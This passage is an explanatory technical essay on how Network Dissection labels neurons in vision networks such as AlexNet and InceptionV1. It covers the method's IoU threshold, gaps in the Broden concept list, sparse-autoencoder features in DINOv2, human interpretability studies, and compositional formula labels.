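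The families become more complex from layer to layer. The first layer mostly contains filters for short edges and colour contrasts. In the third, about a quarter of the neurons respond to lines, and some respond to tiny curves. The fourth has neurons that respond to larger curves, small circles and eyes. The fifth, called mixed3b, has neurons that respond to spirals and S-shapes, and boundary detectors, which combine several cues that one object ends and another begins.

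Bau and colleagues had already run Network Dissection on versions of this network, so the team could compare its own interpretations of the neurons with the program's labels. In the layer mixed3b, many neurons looked like detectors of curves, divots (small notches in an outline), boundaries or eyes, but the program had labelled them as something else that they matched only weakly. The label was often an object that the team thought such an early layer was unlikely to detect.

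Weak matches like these are easy to get. A neuron that detects boundaries responds at the edges of chairs, dogs and cars, and none of Broden's six categories covers edges in general. All of the neuron's scores will be low, but an object can pass the 0.04 threshold even if most of the neuron's active area lies outside that object.

For unit 372, the best match was "cat", but the neuron appears to detect left-oriented whiskers. Broden had no label for these because its makers had dropped words such as "left". A more exact list might not have helped. The layer's activation map has 28 by 28 positions for an image 224 pixels wide, so neighbouring positions are 8 pixels apart. A whisker one pixel wide fills about an eighth of an 8-by-8 square that it crosses. Even if the list had an entry for exactly these whiskers, and the neuron were on in exactly the squares that contain one, the IoU would be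 only about 0.125. If cats cover 1% of the pixels and the neuron is active on 0.5%, "cat" reaches the same score once a third of the active area lies on cats, which could easily happen with a neuron that responds to cats' whiskers.

Someone who wants to know how the network recognizes cats might conclude from the label "cat" that the network already does so by the fifth layer. If the team is right, this neuron provides only one clue, which later layers have to combine with others.

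### What a single filter can detect

Some object labels for neurons in AlexNet's first layer must be wrong. Each neuron in that layer computes a weighted sum of 363 numbers, the three colour values of every pixel in an 11-by-11 patch. A patch of clear sky and a patch of a blue shirt can contain the same 363 numbers, so no choice of weights could make a neuron respond to that sky but not that shirt.

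A single filter can't detect every kind of sky. If its weights favour blue over orange, the weighted sum is high for a noon sky and low for a sunset. Even "edge" is too general a label for one filter. AlexNet measures pixel values as differences from an average image, so swapping light and dark reverses the sign of the weighted sum. A neuron that responds to an edge with the light side on the left therefore responds little or not at all when the light side is on the right.

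In InceptionV1, some second-layer neurons respond to an edge whichever side is lighter, because they add up the outputs of first-layer neurons with opposite weights. Later layers combine edges into curves and curves into circles. Each layer can ignore a few more irrelevant differences or require a few more features to appear together, and recognizing a cat in any pose takes many steps of both kinds.

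### From 7 pixels to 91

The other limit is the size of the receptive field. Each mixed layer of InceptionV1 has four parallel branches with windows of different sizes, and joins their outputs. To find the largest receptive field in mixed3b, we can follow the route through the biggest windows. Each step widens the field by one less than the window's width, multiplied by the distance in image pixels between neighbouring positions before the step.

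| Step | Window width | Distance between positions before the step | Receptive field width |
|---|---|---|---|
| First layer (conv2d0) | 7 | 1 | 7 |
| Pooling | 3 | 2 | 11 |
| Second layer (conv2d1) | 1 | 4 | 11 |
| Third layer (conv2d2) | 3 | 4 | 19 |
| Pooling | 3 | 4 | 27 |
| Fourth layer (mixed3a), 5×5 branch | 5 | 8 | 59 |
| Fifth layer (mixed3b), 5×5 branch | 5 | 8 | 91 |

Pooling keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, which makes the map coarser. A neuron in the 5×5 branch of mixed3b can therefore depend on a square of 91 by 91 pixels, about a sixth of the image. In the other branches, the squares are 59 or 75 pixels wide.

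Many of these neurons are in the branch with the largest receptive field. Dynamically Typed's *Distill*, a newsletter summary of research by Voss and colleagues, reports that all 30 curve-related features of mixed3b are in its 5×5 branch. In the usual numbering of the layer's 480 neurons, this branch covers units 320 to 415, which would include unit 372.

A cat's face often fits within the 91-pixel receptive field of a mixed3b neuron, and so does a whole cat at some distance, so the field's size alone doesn't rule out neurons that detect small objects. The part of the field that matters in practice is probably smaller, as it was in AlexNet, but may still be large enough for a small head.

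The team did find crude detectors for very small heads in this layer, along with neurons that seemed to be early steps towards detecting animal body parts but still responded to many other things. "Head" or "leg" could be a partly correct label for some of these. *Feature Visualization*, which presents optimized images for each layer of the network, reports parts of objects slightly later, from layer 4a onwards, and describes the textures in layer 3b as "still very local". The two readings rely on similar images but differ by one layer, so there is no agreed depth below which every object label must be wrong.

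The same rule gives receptive fields of 11, 51, 99, 131 and 163 pixels for AlexNet's five convolutional layers. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues give 19 and 195 pixels for the first and last layers because they include the pooling step that follows each. The receptive field of mixed3b is closest in size to that of AlexNet's third layer. The argument from a single filter applies only to AlexNet's first layer.

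### Where people and the program disagreed

Bau and colleagues published examples from every layer of two AlexNets, one trained on places and one on objects. For three neurons in each layer, they show the program's label next to a description that people wrote. Many of the 30 pairs agree, such as "grass" and "grass" or "wheel" and "wheels". These do not:

| Layer | Network trained on | Program's label | People's description |
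|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Places | veined | green |
| 1 | Objects | sky | blue |
| 2 | Places | lacelike | black and white |
| 2 | Objects | woven | yellow |
| 3 | Objects | food | orange |
| 3 | Objects | dotted | "nosed" |
| 4 | Places | chequered | windows |
| 4 | Places | crosswalk | horizontal lines |
| 5 | Objects | cat | animal faces |

In four of the nine cases, people named a colour from the spectrum, while the program named a texture twice, a material once and an object once. This is consistent with the disadvantage that common concepts such as colours have under the IoU. For the first-layer "sky" neuron, the human label was closer, because a single filter on 11 by 11 pixels can respond to blue but not to sky as such.

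The "crosswalk" neuron is harder to judge. The network was trained on images of places, where crosswalks are useful clues, and by the fourth layer it could have learned to recognize a crosswalk's stripes. But "horizontal lines" is a simpler description, and it could also explain the match because crosswalks contain many such lines.

People sometimes chose the more specific label. They described one neuron as responding to windows, while the program matched it to the texture "chequered". The program's label may have been more accurate. If a neuron responds to any regular grid, the images of places that activate it most strongly are likely to include many buildings, and people looking at them will see windows. People can mistake something that often appears with a feature for the feature itself, and the program's labels can have the same error, so people's descriptions aren't a reliable standard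 for checking them.

### How raters judged the labels in each layer

The examples don't show how common such disagreements are, but Bau and colleagues also had people rate labels throughout the AlexNet trained on places. They started with descriptions from their group's 2014 study, in which three workers each wrote a short phrase for a neuron and recorded their confidence. Zhou and colleagues explain that they kept the most common phrase or, if the workers disagreed, the one with the highest confidence. The researchers then set aside the neurons whose phrase other raters judged invalid.

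For the remaining neurons, raters voted on either the human phrase or the program's label. The researchers shuffled the two kinds of description and didn't tell raters which was which, to guard against a preference for human answers.

The last two columns of the table cover only the neurons labelled as objects, which Zhou and colleagues reported separately in the journal version.

| Layer | Neurons rated | Human phrases accepted | Program's labels accepted | Object neurons rated | Program's labels accepted for object neurons |
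|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% | 2 | 0% |
| 2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% | 22 | 59% |
| 3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% | 109 | 57% |
| 4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% | 127 | 65% |
| 5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% | 114 | 75% |

The program's labels did worst in the first layer, but object labels can't be the main reason, since only two of the 57 neurons had one. Most of the others had colour or texture labels, and raters accepted 44% of the colour labels and 26% of the texture labels. They accepted 92% of the human phrases for the colour neurons, so people could evidently describe these neurons easily. Bau and colleagues conclude that Broden's colours and textures can match good descriptions for only a minority of first-layer neurons.

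The 0% for first-layer objects is based on only two neurons, and even the human phrases for these two won only half of the votes. The case against object labels in that layer depends much more on what a single filter can compute than on these ratings.

In the second layer, raters accepted 59% of the object labels, or about 13 of 22. They accepted slightly fewer of the colour labels in that layer (53%) and about the same share of the texture labels (58%). For the object neurons, they accepted 68% of the phrases written by people, nine points more than the program's labels. That gap is smaller than for objects in any later layer. Rejecting every object label in the second layer would discard many that people found accurate, so an early object label is a reason to examine the neuron more closely but doesn't prove that the label is wrong.

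Raters could also accept a wrong label, as with the invented blue neuron. In the published examples, people and the program agree on "sky" for one second-layer neuron. With a receptive field of 51 pixels, it may detect something more specific than blue, such as a smooth area that gets lighter towards the horizon. But both judged the neuron by where it was most active, so their agreement can't rule out that it detects something simpler than sky.

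The ratings may also slightly understate Network Dissection's accuracy. They cover 247 third-layer neurons, but only 101 of the layer's 384 neurons pass the 0.04 cutoff in the group's published results for an AlexNet trained on the same collection of places. Many of the rated labels were therefore probably weak matches that the method would not normally count. However, the percentages leave out neurons without a valid human phrase, even though the program gives those a best match too.

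### "Sky" after nine training steps

Bau and colleagues also dissected copies of an AlexNet saved during training, which provides another way to check object labels on early-layer neurons. MIT CSAIL's *55/384 units covering 10 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04* gives the results for the third layer after nine training steps, and its *101/384 units covering 38 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04* gives them after 300,818 steps.

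| | After 9 steps | After 300,818 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons that pass the 0.04 mark | 55 | 101 |
| Distinct concepts | 10 | 38 |
| Highest IoU for "sky" | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Highest IoU for "grass" | 0.05 | 0.08 |

Each step uses 256 images, so after nine steps the network has processed only 2,304 images and its weights are still close to random. Bau and colleagues found that object and part detectors began to appear in the last convolutional layer at about 10,000 steps. Yet after nine steps, at least seven third-layer neurons have object labels: four have "sky", and "grass", "road" and "floor" have one each. The best "sky" neuron scores higher than any "sky" neuron in the trained layer.

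These neurons can't have learned much about the sky. Sky is usually smooth, bright and near the top of a picture, and even nearly random weights can favour smooth or bright areas. Such a preference is probably enough to produce an IoU of 0.09. Most of the other labels visible at this stage are "chequered", a texture with strong contrast, and they may have a similarly simple explanation.

In the third layer, a network with almost no training has more than half as many labelled neurons as the trained one, although their labels cover only about a quarter as many concepts. Training clearly adds variety, but because so many neurons get labels with almost no training, a single third-layer "sky" label with a score of 0.07 or 0.09 is weak evidence that the network has learned to detect sky.

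After full training, the third layer has nine neurons labelled "grass" and seven labelled "tree". MIT CSAIL's *110/384 units covering 40 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04*, which covers the third layer of another trained AlexNet, lists seven neurons each for "grass" and "sky". Grass, sky and foliage have no fixed shape, and a small patch of any of them looks much like a large one. A neuron that responds to thin green lines would often respond to grass, and calling it a grass detector would be a fairly small mistake.

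Labelling a neuron "skyscraper" is a bigger claim, because a skyscraper has a shape and a size. The second of these networks has four neurons with this label, and the highest IoU among them is 0.10. Rows of windows might be enough to activate these neurons, in which case they would also respond to a grid that isn't on a building.

Individual neurons' labels show a similar pattern during training. Zhou and colleagues followed two neurons in the last convolutional layer that were first labelled "road" and ended up labelled "car" and "airplane". On their project page, Bau and colleagues call "road" a visually simple concept. A neuron that responds to flat grey surfaces would match "road" well, and cars and aircraft in photographs often stand on such surfaces. The two neurons may therefore have responded to the ground at first and to the vehicles later.

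### How reliable is the other reading?

The researchers acknowledged that their description of unit 372 is also a judgement, writing only that the neuron appears to detect whiskers. Their comparison with Network Dissection relied on examples from the dataset, which can mislead people in the same way as they mislead the program. They studied some of InceptionV1's neurons closely enough to fill whole articles but gave many others only a few minutes. They described their families of neurons as ad hoc and some of them as categories of convenience.

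A neuron's weights can help with labelling it, because they show which inputs it adds up and where its output goes, but they can also complicate the label. The team found neurons in the fourth layer that looked like triangle detectors. Later layers often seem to use them as detectors of several edges, or combine them with other neurons to find the outlines of convex shapes. "Triangle" may describe the images that activate these neurons but not what the network uses them for.

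Other researchers have since found that networks process feature visualizations, which are optimized images, very differently from natural photographs. A visualization that looks like whiskers to us may therefore activate a neuron through a different path in the network than a photograph of whiskers does.

The curve detectors have the best support. A follow-up article, *Curve Detectors*, examines them in detail and argues that people disagree about such neurons partly because they are making different claims. It is fairly easy to show that a curve is present when one of these neurons is strongly active, but that doesn't establish that the neuron responds to every curve or only to curves. The article also points out that nobody trained the network to find curves, and that finding them in natural images is hard for conventional computer vision. If the program labels one of these neurons with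 a weakly matching object, there are good reasons to prefer "curve", but there is no comparable study of unit 372.

Reading a layer one neuron at a time can also miss features. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the same early layers. A sparse autoencoder is an additional network that re-expresses a layer's activity as many features, only a few of which are active at once. The method revealed curve detectors that were missing from the well-studied family of neurons, and showed that some neurons that had made no sense on their own help represent interpretable features. If unit 372 contributes to several features in this way, "left-oriented whiskers" might describe only one of them, and "cat" could be a poor summary of them all.

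## Feature types that the concept list leaves out

Unit 372 could not get the label "left-oriented whiskers" because Broden has no such entry. When the right concept is missing, a neuron gets the name of another concept on the list if that concept overlaps enough with the neuron's active area. Otherwise, its best score stays below 0.04, and the program treats it like a neuron that responds to nothing in particular.

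Zhou and colleagues warn only about low scores. They write that their method "will not identify units that detect concepts that do not appear in the Broden ...", and give the corner of a room as an example. They add that a neuron for something narrower than any listed concept, such as the leg of a wooden stool, might score too low on "chair" to count as a detector.

Such neurons can also pass the threshold under a wrong name. Suppose a neuron responds to the corners where walls meet the ceiling. Half of its active area lies on walls, which cover 12% of the pixels, and 30% lies on ceilings, which cover 2%. If the active area is 0.5% of all pixels, "wall" scores 0.02 and "ceiling" 0.064, so the program reports a ceiling detector. In a collection where ceilings cover 5% of the pixels, "ceiling" scores only 0.028, and the same neuron counts as uninterpretable. For the stool-leg neuron, if chairs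 cover 2% of the pixels, "chair" passes once about 19% of the active area lies on chairs. That neuron seems more likely to be wrongly labelled a chair detector than to get no label.

### What the early layers of InceptionV1 contain

"An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1" (2020) sorts the neurons in the network's first five layers into families without using a preset list of concepts. The families therefore give some idea of what Broden would need to contain to describe those layers.

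| Family | First appears in layer | What activates the neurons | What Broden offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gabor filters | 1 | a short edge at one angle, with a particular side lighter | textures such as "striped" |
| Colour contrast | 1 | a colour beside its near-opposite, such as blue beside yellow | single colours |
| Curves | 3 | a line that bends in a particular direction | no category for shapes |
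| Black-and-white detectors | 4 | the absence of colour | "black" and "white" as separate entries |
| High-low frequency detectors | 4 | fine detail on one side, a smooth area on the other | textures, which describe one surface at a time |
| Boundary detectors | 5 | several signs that one object ends and another begins | no category for edges |
| Oriented fur detectors | 5 | fur that parts in a particular direction, like hair on a head | "hair" |

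Most of these neurons respond to a relation between neighbouring areas, but Broden labels each pixel by what it belongs to. An annotator can outline a lamp, but neither the blue area nor the yellow one is "blue beside yellow" on its own. The annotator could mark a strip along the border, but the IoU would then depend on the strip's width. If the neuron's active strip is 8 pixels wide and the annotator marks 2 of them, the IoU is at most 0.25.

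In the black-and-white detector that the guide examines, almost all of the large input weights are negative and come from colour detectors, so the neuron is active roughly when none of those detectors is. Broden has no entry for a lack of colour. If the neuron is active throughout greyscale photographs, its active area divides among black, grey and white. A colour of average prevalence needs 74% of the active area to pass the 0.04 threshold, so none of the three is likely to pass.

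Broden has no exact label for any orientation-specific neuron, because it excludes words such as "left" and "top" and its textures don't specify angles. The 2020 revision of Network Dissection brought positions back by splitting objects into halves, but a label such as "left half of a car" still can't describe which way a line runs.

This affects many neurons, because families often consist of the same detector repeated in different orientations or colours. According to the guide, a dozen copies is not unusual. If Broden included "curve", all the curve detectors would share that label, and a count of distinct concepts would treat them as one.

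### High-low frequency detectors

*High-Low Frequency Detectors* (Schubert et al., 2021) describes fifteen neurons in mixed3a, the fourth layer of InceptionV1, that respond when fine detail on one side meets a smooth area on the other. The name refers to spatial frequency, which measures how quickly brightness changes from place to place. A knitted jumper has a high spatial frequency and a clear sky has a low one. The researchers found these neurons while working through the network's early layers and write that they would not have expected the feature in advance. Few people would have thought to put it on a concept list.

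They first checked this description with feature visualizations, which are made by starting from random noise and changing pixels to raise the neuron's activation. Any pattern in the resulting image is there because it made the neuron more active. The images for all of these neurons showed the same contrast between fine and coarse detail. For unit 136, the researchers also optimized for a varied set of images, and the contrast appeared in every one.

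They then looked at the photographs that activated unit 136 most. Many showed a sharp object against a blurred background, such as the mesh of a microphone or the tiny feathers on a hummingbird's head. But the neuron also responded to the text of a watermark and to the brushed metal of an MP3 player next to its shiny screen. The researchers don't count these neurons as boundary detectors, because a change in detail can activate them even where no object ends.

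In photographs, a sharp object usually differs from its background in colour and brightness as well as sharpness. The researchers therefore drew artificial images with a fine pattern on one side and a coarse pattern on the other, rotated them, and varied the ratio between the two frequencies. Each neuron responded to a limited range of orientations, and together the neurons cover all 360 degrees.

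The weights show that a detector for fine detail on the left gets its strongest inputs mostly from earlier neurons that respond to a texture whichever way it is turned, rather than from neurons that already distinguish left from right. These inputs form two groups, one for fine textures and one for coarse. Every detector in the family uses the same two groups, but in a different arrangement.

To confirm the grouping, Schubert and colleagues approximated the weights with a form of non-negative matrix factorization, which splits a table of numbers into a few simple patterns. For one detector, let *W* be the weight that connects it to earlier neuron *i* at position *x*. Then

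$$W_{i,x} \approx h_i u_x + l_i v_x$$

The numbers *h* and *l* can't be negative, and they show how strongly neuron *i* belongs to the fine group and the coarse group. The numbers *u* and *v* can have either sign, and they show whether each group excites or inhibits the detector at position *x*. In the fitted weights, *v* is close to −*u*. If *H* and *L* stand for the activity of the two groups, weighted by *h* and *l*, the detector's input is therefore roughly

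$$\sum_x u_x\,\bigl(H(x) - L(x)\bigr)$$

If *u* is positive on the left and negative on the right, the sum is large when fine detail on the left borders a smooth area on the right. An even texture has little effect because the contributions from the two sides nearly cancel.

The researchers tested the two groups separately with artificial textures and found that their responses depended on frequency and hardly at all on orientation. However, the fine group also responds slightly to bright green and magenta. One of the earlier neurons already detects texture contrast in a particular direction, although the detectors seem to use it just as a sign of fine detail. InceptionV1 also has a narrow stage between the two layers that may make the groups look cleaner than they otherwise would, but similar groups appear in networks without it.

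The next layer uses the family mainly to find boundaries. Of the 20 mixed3b neurons most strongly connected to the family, eight help detect boundaries, and they mostly ignore which side has the finer detail. Unit 345, which detects vertical boundaries, gets strong positive weights from detectors of both directions and combines them with edges, colour contrasts and the ends of lines. Negative weights let a later neuron respond only where a surface continues without a break.

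Schubert and colleagues found similar neurons in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and a 50-layer ResNet, always between 29% and 33% of the way through the network. They also found candidates in an AlexNet trained on places. The program has therefore probably labelled such neurons as textures or objects in the AlexNets that Bau and colleagues dissected.

The feature makes sense in hindsight, since the blur of an out-of-focus area, which photographers call bokeh, can be a cue to depth. But the people who annotated Broden's source collections had little reason to mark where fine detail ends.

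Neuroscientists faced a similar problem with real brain cells. Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026) point out in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* that earlier studies of which image changes a visual neuron tolerates used stimuli chosen in advance, such as gratings or faces. They showed mice 5,100 photographs and trained a network to predict the responses of individual neurons in the primary visual cortex. They then used the network to generate 20 images per neuron that differed from each other as much as possible but should all activate it strongly. When they showed the mice these images, the neurons responded at 75% of the level for their single best image, fairly close to the 85% that the network predicted.

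In many neurons, one part of the receptive field accepted different pieces of a fine texture, and the other required a fixed, coarser pattern. In images that strongly activate these neurons, the division between the two parts tends to follow object boundaries. In the University of Göttingen's announcement, Andreas Tolias, one of the researchers, contrasts these neurons with the classic cells of the visual cortex, which respond to edges in brightness. The neurons match InceptionV1's detectors only loosely, because those detectors accept coarse detail in general and don't require a fixed pattern.

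In the mouse study, Ding and colleagues ran more than 41 million crops of natural images through their network, and only 0.006% produced responses as strong as those they required of the generated images. Broden has far fewer images. Artificial neurons may be less selective than mouse neurons, but a labelling method that uses only existing photographs could easily miss what a neuron responds to most.

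### Features that no single neuron shows

The InceptionV1 families also leave out features spread over several neurons, because the team built the families one neuron at a time. Liv Gorton looked for such features in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, using sparse autoencoders on the same five layers.

The team had been unable to assign neuron 44 in the second layer to any family. The autoencoder splits its activity into several simpler features, which respond to brightness gradients in various directions, colour contrasts and edges. One of them appears to respond fairly consistently to a brightness gradient, another feature missing from Broden's list of concepts.

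Neurons with a fitting family label can also respond to a mix of features. Schubert and colleagues classify unit 376 of mixed3b as a boundary detector. Gorton found that it prefers boundaries with fur on one side, and the autoencoder separates it into a general boundary detector and one for fur boundaries.

Unit 359 responds to curves in two very different orientations. Its main components are a feature for each orientation and a third that responds to both. Gorton suspected that this third feature was an error of the method and trained two more autoencoders with a stronger penalty on activity. As the penalty increased, the third feature became weaker and the other two became stronger.

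Gorton found the missing curve detectors by drawing artificial curves with many orientations and radii and comparing the responses of neurons and features. Someone who examined only the neurons would have concluded that the network could not detect curves at those orientations.

Gorton calls the work a very early report and presents examples without claiming a systematic survey. In the two mixed layers, each autoencoder covered only one branch. A later experiment on all the branches of mixed3b found that many features are probably spread across them, so the single-branch autoencoders must have missed some. The features were also named much as the families were, mainly from photographs and optimized images, although Gorton included photographs that produced weak as well as strong activity.

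### Thirty-two thousand features of DINOv2

Researchers have since applied sparse autoencoders to much larger vision models. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) catalogued the features of DINOv2, a vision transformer trained on unlabelled images. A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and represents each patch by a list of numbers called a token. The version in the paper has 256 patch tokens, one token for the whole image, and four extra tokens called registers, which the model can use for information that doesn't belong to any one patch.

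The autoencoder describes each token with about 8 of 32,000 possible features, which is enough to reproduce over 88% of the variation in the tokens. Nobody named the features beforehand. To find features worth examining, the researchers measured how much each one contributed to naming the object in an image, outlining objects, and estimating depth.

Fel and colleagues found that several of the most important features for naming objects are active everywhere except on the object. They call these "Elsewhere" concepts. One such feature for rabbits is active in the area around the rabbit and stops being active if the rabbit is removed. Network Dissection would label this feature badly because it shares no pixels with the rabbit. "Rabbit" would score zero, and the highest score would go to whatever tends to surround rabbits, such as grass.

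The 50 features that matter most for outlining objects are all active along contours. They follow the edges of an animal's ear and a tower in much the same way, so an object's name would be the wrong label for them.

To study depth, the researchers altered images to remove particular clues, for example by blurring them to suppress shadows, and recorded which features changed. Most of the important features fell into three groups. The first responds to perspective, such as converging lines, and the second to soft shadows and gradual changes in light. The third responds to abrupt changes in fine detail, much like InceptionV1's high-low frequency detectors. Some features respond to several of these clues.

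Other features depend on a patch's position in the image. Some are active only at the left or the bottom, whatever the image shows. Network Dissection would probably label a bottom-of-the-image feature "floor" or "road".

Hundreds of features appear only in the registers. They respond to properties of the whole picture, such as motion blur, lighting style, wide-angle lens distortion, or the patterns of light that water casts. A register has no position in the image, so these features have no activation map to compare with an outline. Even if "motion blur" were added to the list, the IoU couldn't be computed.

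Thasarathan and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for features that only one of several models uses. Those unique to DINOv2 included features for surfaces that slope uphill and for groups of objects at different depths. In SigLIP, a model that learned from images and their captions, they found features that respond both to a thing and to text about it. The concept list seems to need some additions specific to each model.

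It is hard to verify how many of these features have a clear meaning. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) compared a score they had checked in a user study with the usual quality measures for vision autoencoders, such as how well the autoencoder reproduces the original activity and how few features it uses. For this score, a language model guesses a feature's concept from captions of image patches, then uses the guess to predict the feature's activity on other images. The usual measures didn't correlate with the score or with one another.

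The 88% figure for DINOv2 is therefore weak evidence that its 32,000 features are understandable. Autoencoders can also produce different features each time someone trains them. Fel and colleagues reduced this problem by restricting every feature to a blend of real activity patterns, which makes the catalogue more repeatable but does not show that its descriptions are right. The "Elsewhere" features have better support than most because the researchers tested what happens when the object disappears.

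### What a count of detectors measures

Gaps in the list also distort comparisons between networks. Zhou and colleagues measure a layer's interpretability by its number of unique detectors, which is the number of distinct concepts that at least one neuron matches above 0.04. This number goes up when neurons respond more cleanly, but also when the list includes more of what they respond to.

Broden's concept list affects comparisons between layers because it has only 90 names for materials, textures and colours. A layer of perfectly clear colour and texture neurons could have at most 90 unique detectors, however many neurons it had. In every architecture that Zhou and colleagues tested, later layers had more object and scene detectors.

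Some of the increase occurs because neurons in later layers are easier to describe. In AlexNet, people found valid descriptions for a larger share of neurons in the last convolutional layer than in the first. But between those layers, raters' acceptance of the program's labels rose by 34 percentage points, while their acceptance of phrases written by people rose by only 9. This suggests that the concept list also fits the last layer better.

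Comparisons of architectures have a similar problem. ResNet has the most unique detectors, followed by DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that this count might favour large networks, and VGG has the most unique detectors as a share of the layer's neurons.

They also tripled the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet to 768 neurons. The number of unique detectors rose considerably, while accuracy stayed within about half a percentage point of the original. Widening the layer further, to 1,024 or 2,048 neurons, added little. The researchers suggest that AlexNet may be unable to separate more concepts, or that more wouldn't help it recognize scenes. The additional neurons may also have detected things that Broden doesn't label.

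The number of unique detectors also depends on the training task. Networks trained on places have more than networks trained on objects. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to scenes consisting of many objects, which is plausible. But Broden takes all its scenes and many of its objects from ADE, a collection of annotated scenes, so its concept list may suit networks trained on places particularly well.

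The results for self-supervised networks, which learn from tasks that need no human labels, are the hardest to interpret. Zhou and colleagues dissected twelve of these networks, trained on tasks such as solving image jigsaws, colouring grey photographs, putting video frames in order, and predicting the sound that goes with a picture. The networks had many texture detectors but relatively few object detectors, and they ranked below the supervised networks. The researchers conclude that such tasks are much weaker at producing interpretable concepts than training on a large labelled collection.

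The neurons may be less clear, or they may be clear detectors of features that aren't on the list. A network trained to estimate how a camera moved could make good use of slopes, blur and direction, none of which are in Broden. The network that coloured grey photographs had almost no colour detectors, because it never received colour as input. The features a network learns evidently depend on its task, and Broden's concepts weren't chosen with these tasks in mind.

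Researchers can separate the two explanations by testing how well people understand the features without a concept list. If self-supervised features are less clear, people should find it harder to predict where or when they are active. If the list is at fault, people should predict this about as well as they do for supervised networks.

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) ran a large test of this sort and published more than 130,000 responses. Participants looked at images that activated a neuron strongly and others that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new images would activate it strongly. Larger models and larger training sets didn't make neurons easier to understand.

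In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) found a flaw in this design. They replaced the strongly activating images with ones from the middle of the neuron's activation range, which contain almost no information about it. Participants should then have been right half the time, but they chose correctly in 60.0% of the trials for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer. Participants could still rule out images by working out what the neuron did not respond to. Relative to these baselines, the transformer scored higher than the ResNet, although its raw score was lower.

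In their own test, Colin and colleagues replaced the choice between two images with two other tasks. Participants studied an optimized image and nine photographs with heatmaps showing where the feature was. They then either clicked where they expected the feature in a new photograph or described the feature in their own words. The researchers collected 13,400 valid responses from 377 people and compared six vision transformers, using features from sparse autoencoders instead of single neurons. A click score of 50 is chance level.

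| Model | Training | Click score | Agreement between descriptions | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | human labels | 86.0 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S (smaller) | human labels | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | images with text | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | no labels | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | images with text | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | no labels | 71.0 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

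The supervised model of the same size scored higher than both self-supervised models on click accuracy and agreement. Clicking on a picture requires no vocabulary, so a missing word can't explain the difference. The self-supervised features in these models seem harder to understand. But participants were most confident about DINOv2, the model on which their clicks were least accurate, so people can feel sure of a name that doesn't fit.

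The result may still favour supervised models somewhat, because Colin and colleagues chose the features that mattered most for naming ImageNet classes, which is close to what supervised models learn to do. A test of the features that matter for estimating depth might turn out differently. DINOv3 also did much better than DINOv2 and nearly matched the smaller supervised model, so the lack of labels can't be the only cause. Across the six models, features were easier to understand when their activity was confined to a small area.

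The two approaches also differ in how their scores relate to performance. In Network Dissection, networks with more unique object detectors tended to have features that classified images more accurately. Colin and colleagues found no correlation between their human scores and performance on any benchmark they examined. The networks differ, so the comparison is only weak evidence, but a count based on names for objects and scenes may rise with accuracy only because the classification tests reward the same categories.

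Colin and colleagues didn't test the twelve older networks, so the ranking of those networks remains unsettled. Someone could run the click test on their neurons, including the unlabelled ones, which scored below 0.04. If people can locate the activity of the unlabelled neurons about as well as that of the labelled ones, many of the neurons missing from the count are clear detectors of things that Broden doesn't name.

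## Combined concepts, larger vocabularies and free-text labels

A list of concepts with no entry for sports fields may have entries for baseball fields, tennis courts and bullrings. If a neuron responds to all of them, a program can describe it better by combining the entries than by picking one. Other methods let researchers supply their own words, or use a language model to write the description.

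### Formulas built from listed concepts

In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) kept Network Dissection's outlines and IoU but allowed labels to be logical formulas using AND, OR and NOT. The formulas apply to each pixel separately, so "water AND blue" covers the pixels with both labels, and "water AND NOT blue" covers the water pixels not labelled blue.

Mu and Andreas used 1,105 concepts and three ways to attach each further concept (AND, OR, AND NOT), which gives about 12 billion formulas of up to three concepts. That is too many to score, so they used a beam search. It starts with the ten best single concepts, extends each one with every concept on the list, keeps the ten best formulas and repeats.

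Mu and Andreas labelled the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on images of places. The mean IoU rose from 0.059 with single concepts to 0.099 with formulas of up to ten concepts, and longer formulas added little. One of the clearest gains was for unit 106, which Network Dissection labels "bullring" with an IoU of 0.05. The best three-concept formula scores 0.12 and the best ten-concept formula 0.17. The ten-concept formula combines bullrings with seven other playing areas, mostly for baseball and racket sports, and excludes football fields and railings. They conclude that the neuron detects sports fields in general, apart from football fields.

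They also read the ten-concept formulas of 128 randomly chosen neurons and sorted them by what the concepts had in common:

| Concepts in the formula | Neurons |
|---|---|
| Related in meaning, such as kinds of tower | 50 |
| Similar in appearance but not obviously related in meaning | 28 |
| One concept with an exception, such as water that isn't blue | 10 |
| At least some unrelated concepts | 40 |

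Mu and Andreas count the first three groups, 69% of the neurons, as meaningful combinations. They call the remaining 31% polysemantic, meaning that each neuron responds to several unrelated features.

Formulas are useful but limited for the 28 neurons in the second row. For example, one neuron's formula is "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". Mu and Andreas interpret the neuron as a detector of vertical rails, a concept Broden doesn't list. The formula hints at what the three objects share, which a single label would not, but a person still has to look at the pictures and think of rails. Some of the 40 polysemantic neurons may also detect a single shape or pattern that nobody recognized in an odd collection of objects.

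Formulas can't describe features that depend on neighbouring areas, because each operator works on one pixel at a time. For a neuron that responds to blue beside yellow, "blue AND yellow" matches nothing, since each pixel in Broden has only one colour name. "Blue OR yellow" matches every blue or yellow surface, even where the two don't meet. Mu and Andreas left relations such as "above" and "below" for later work.

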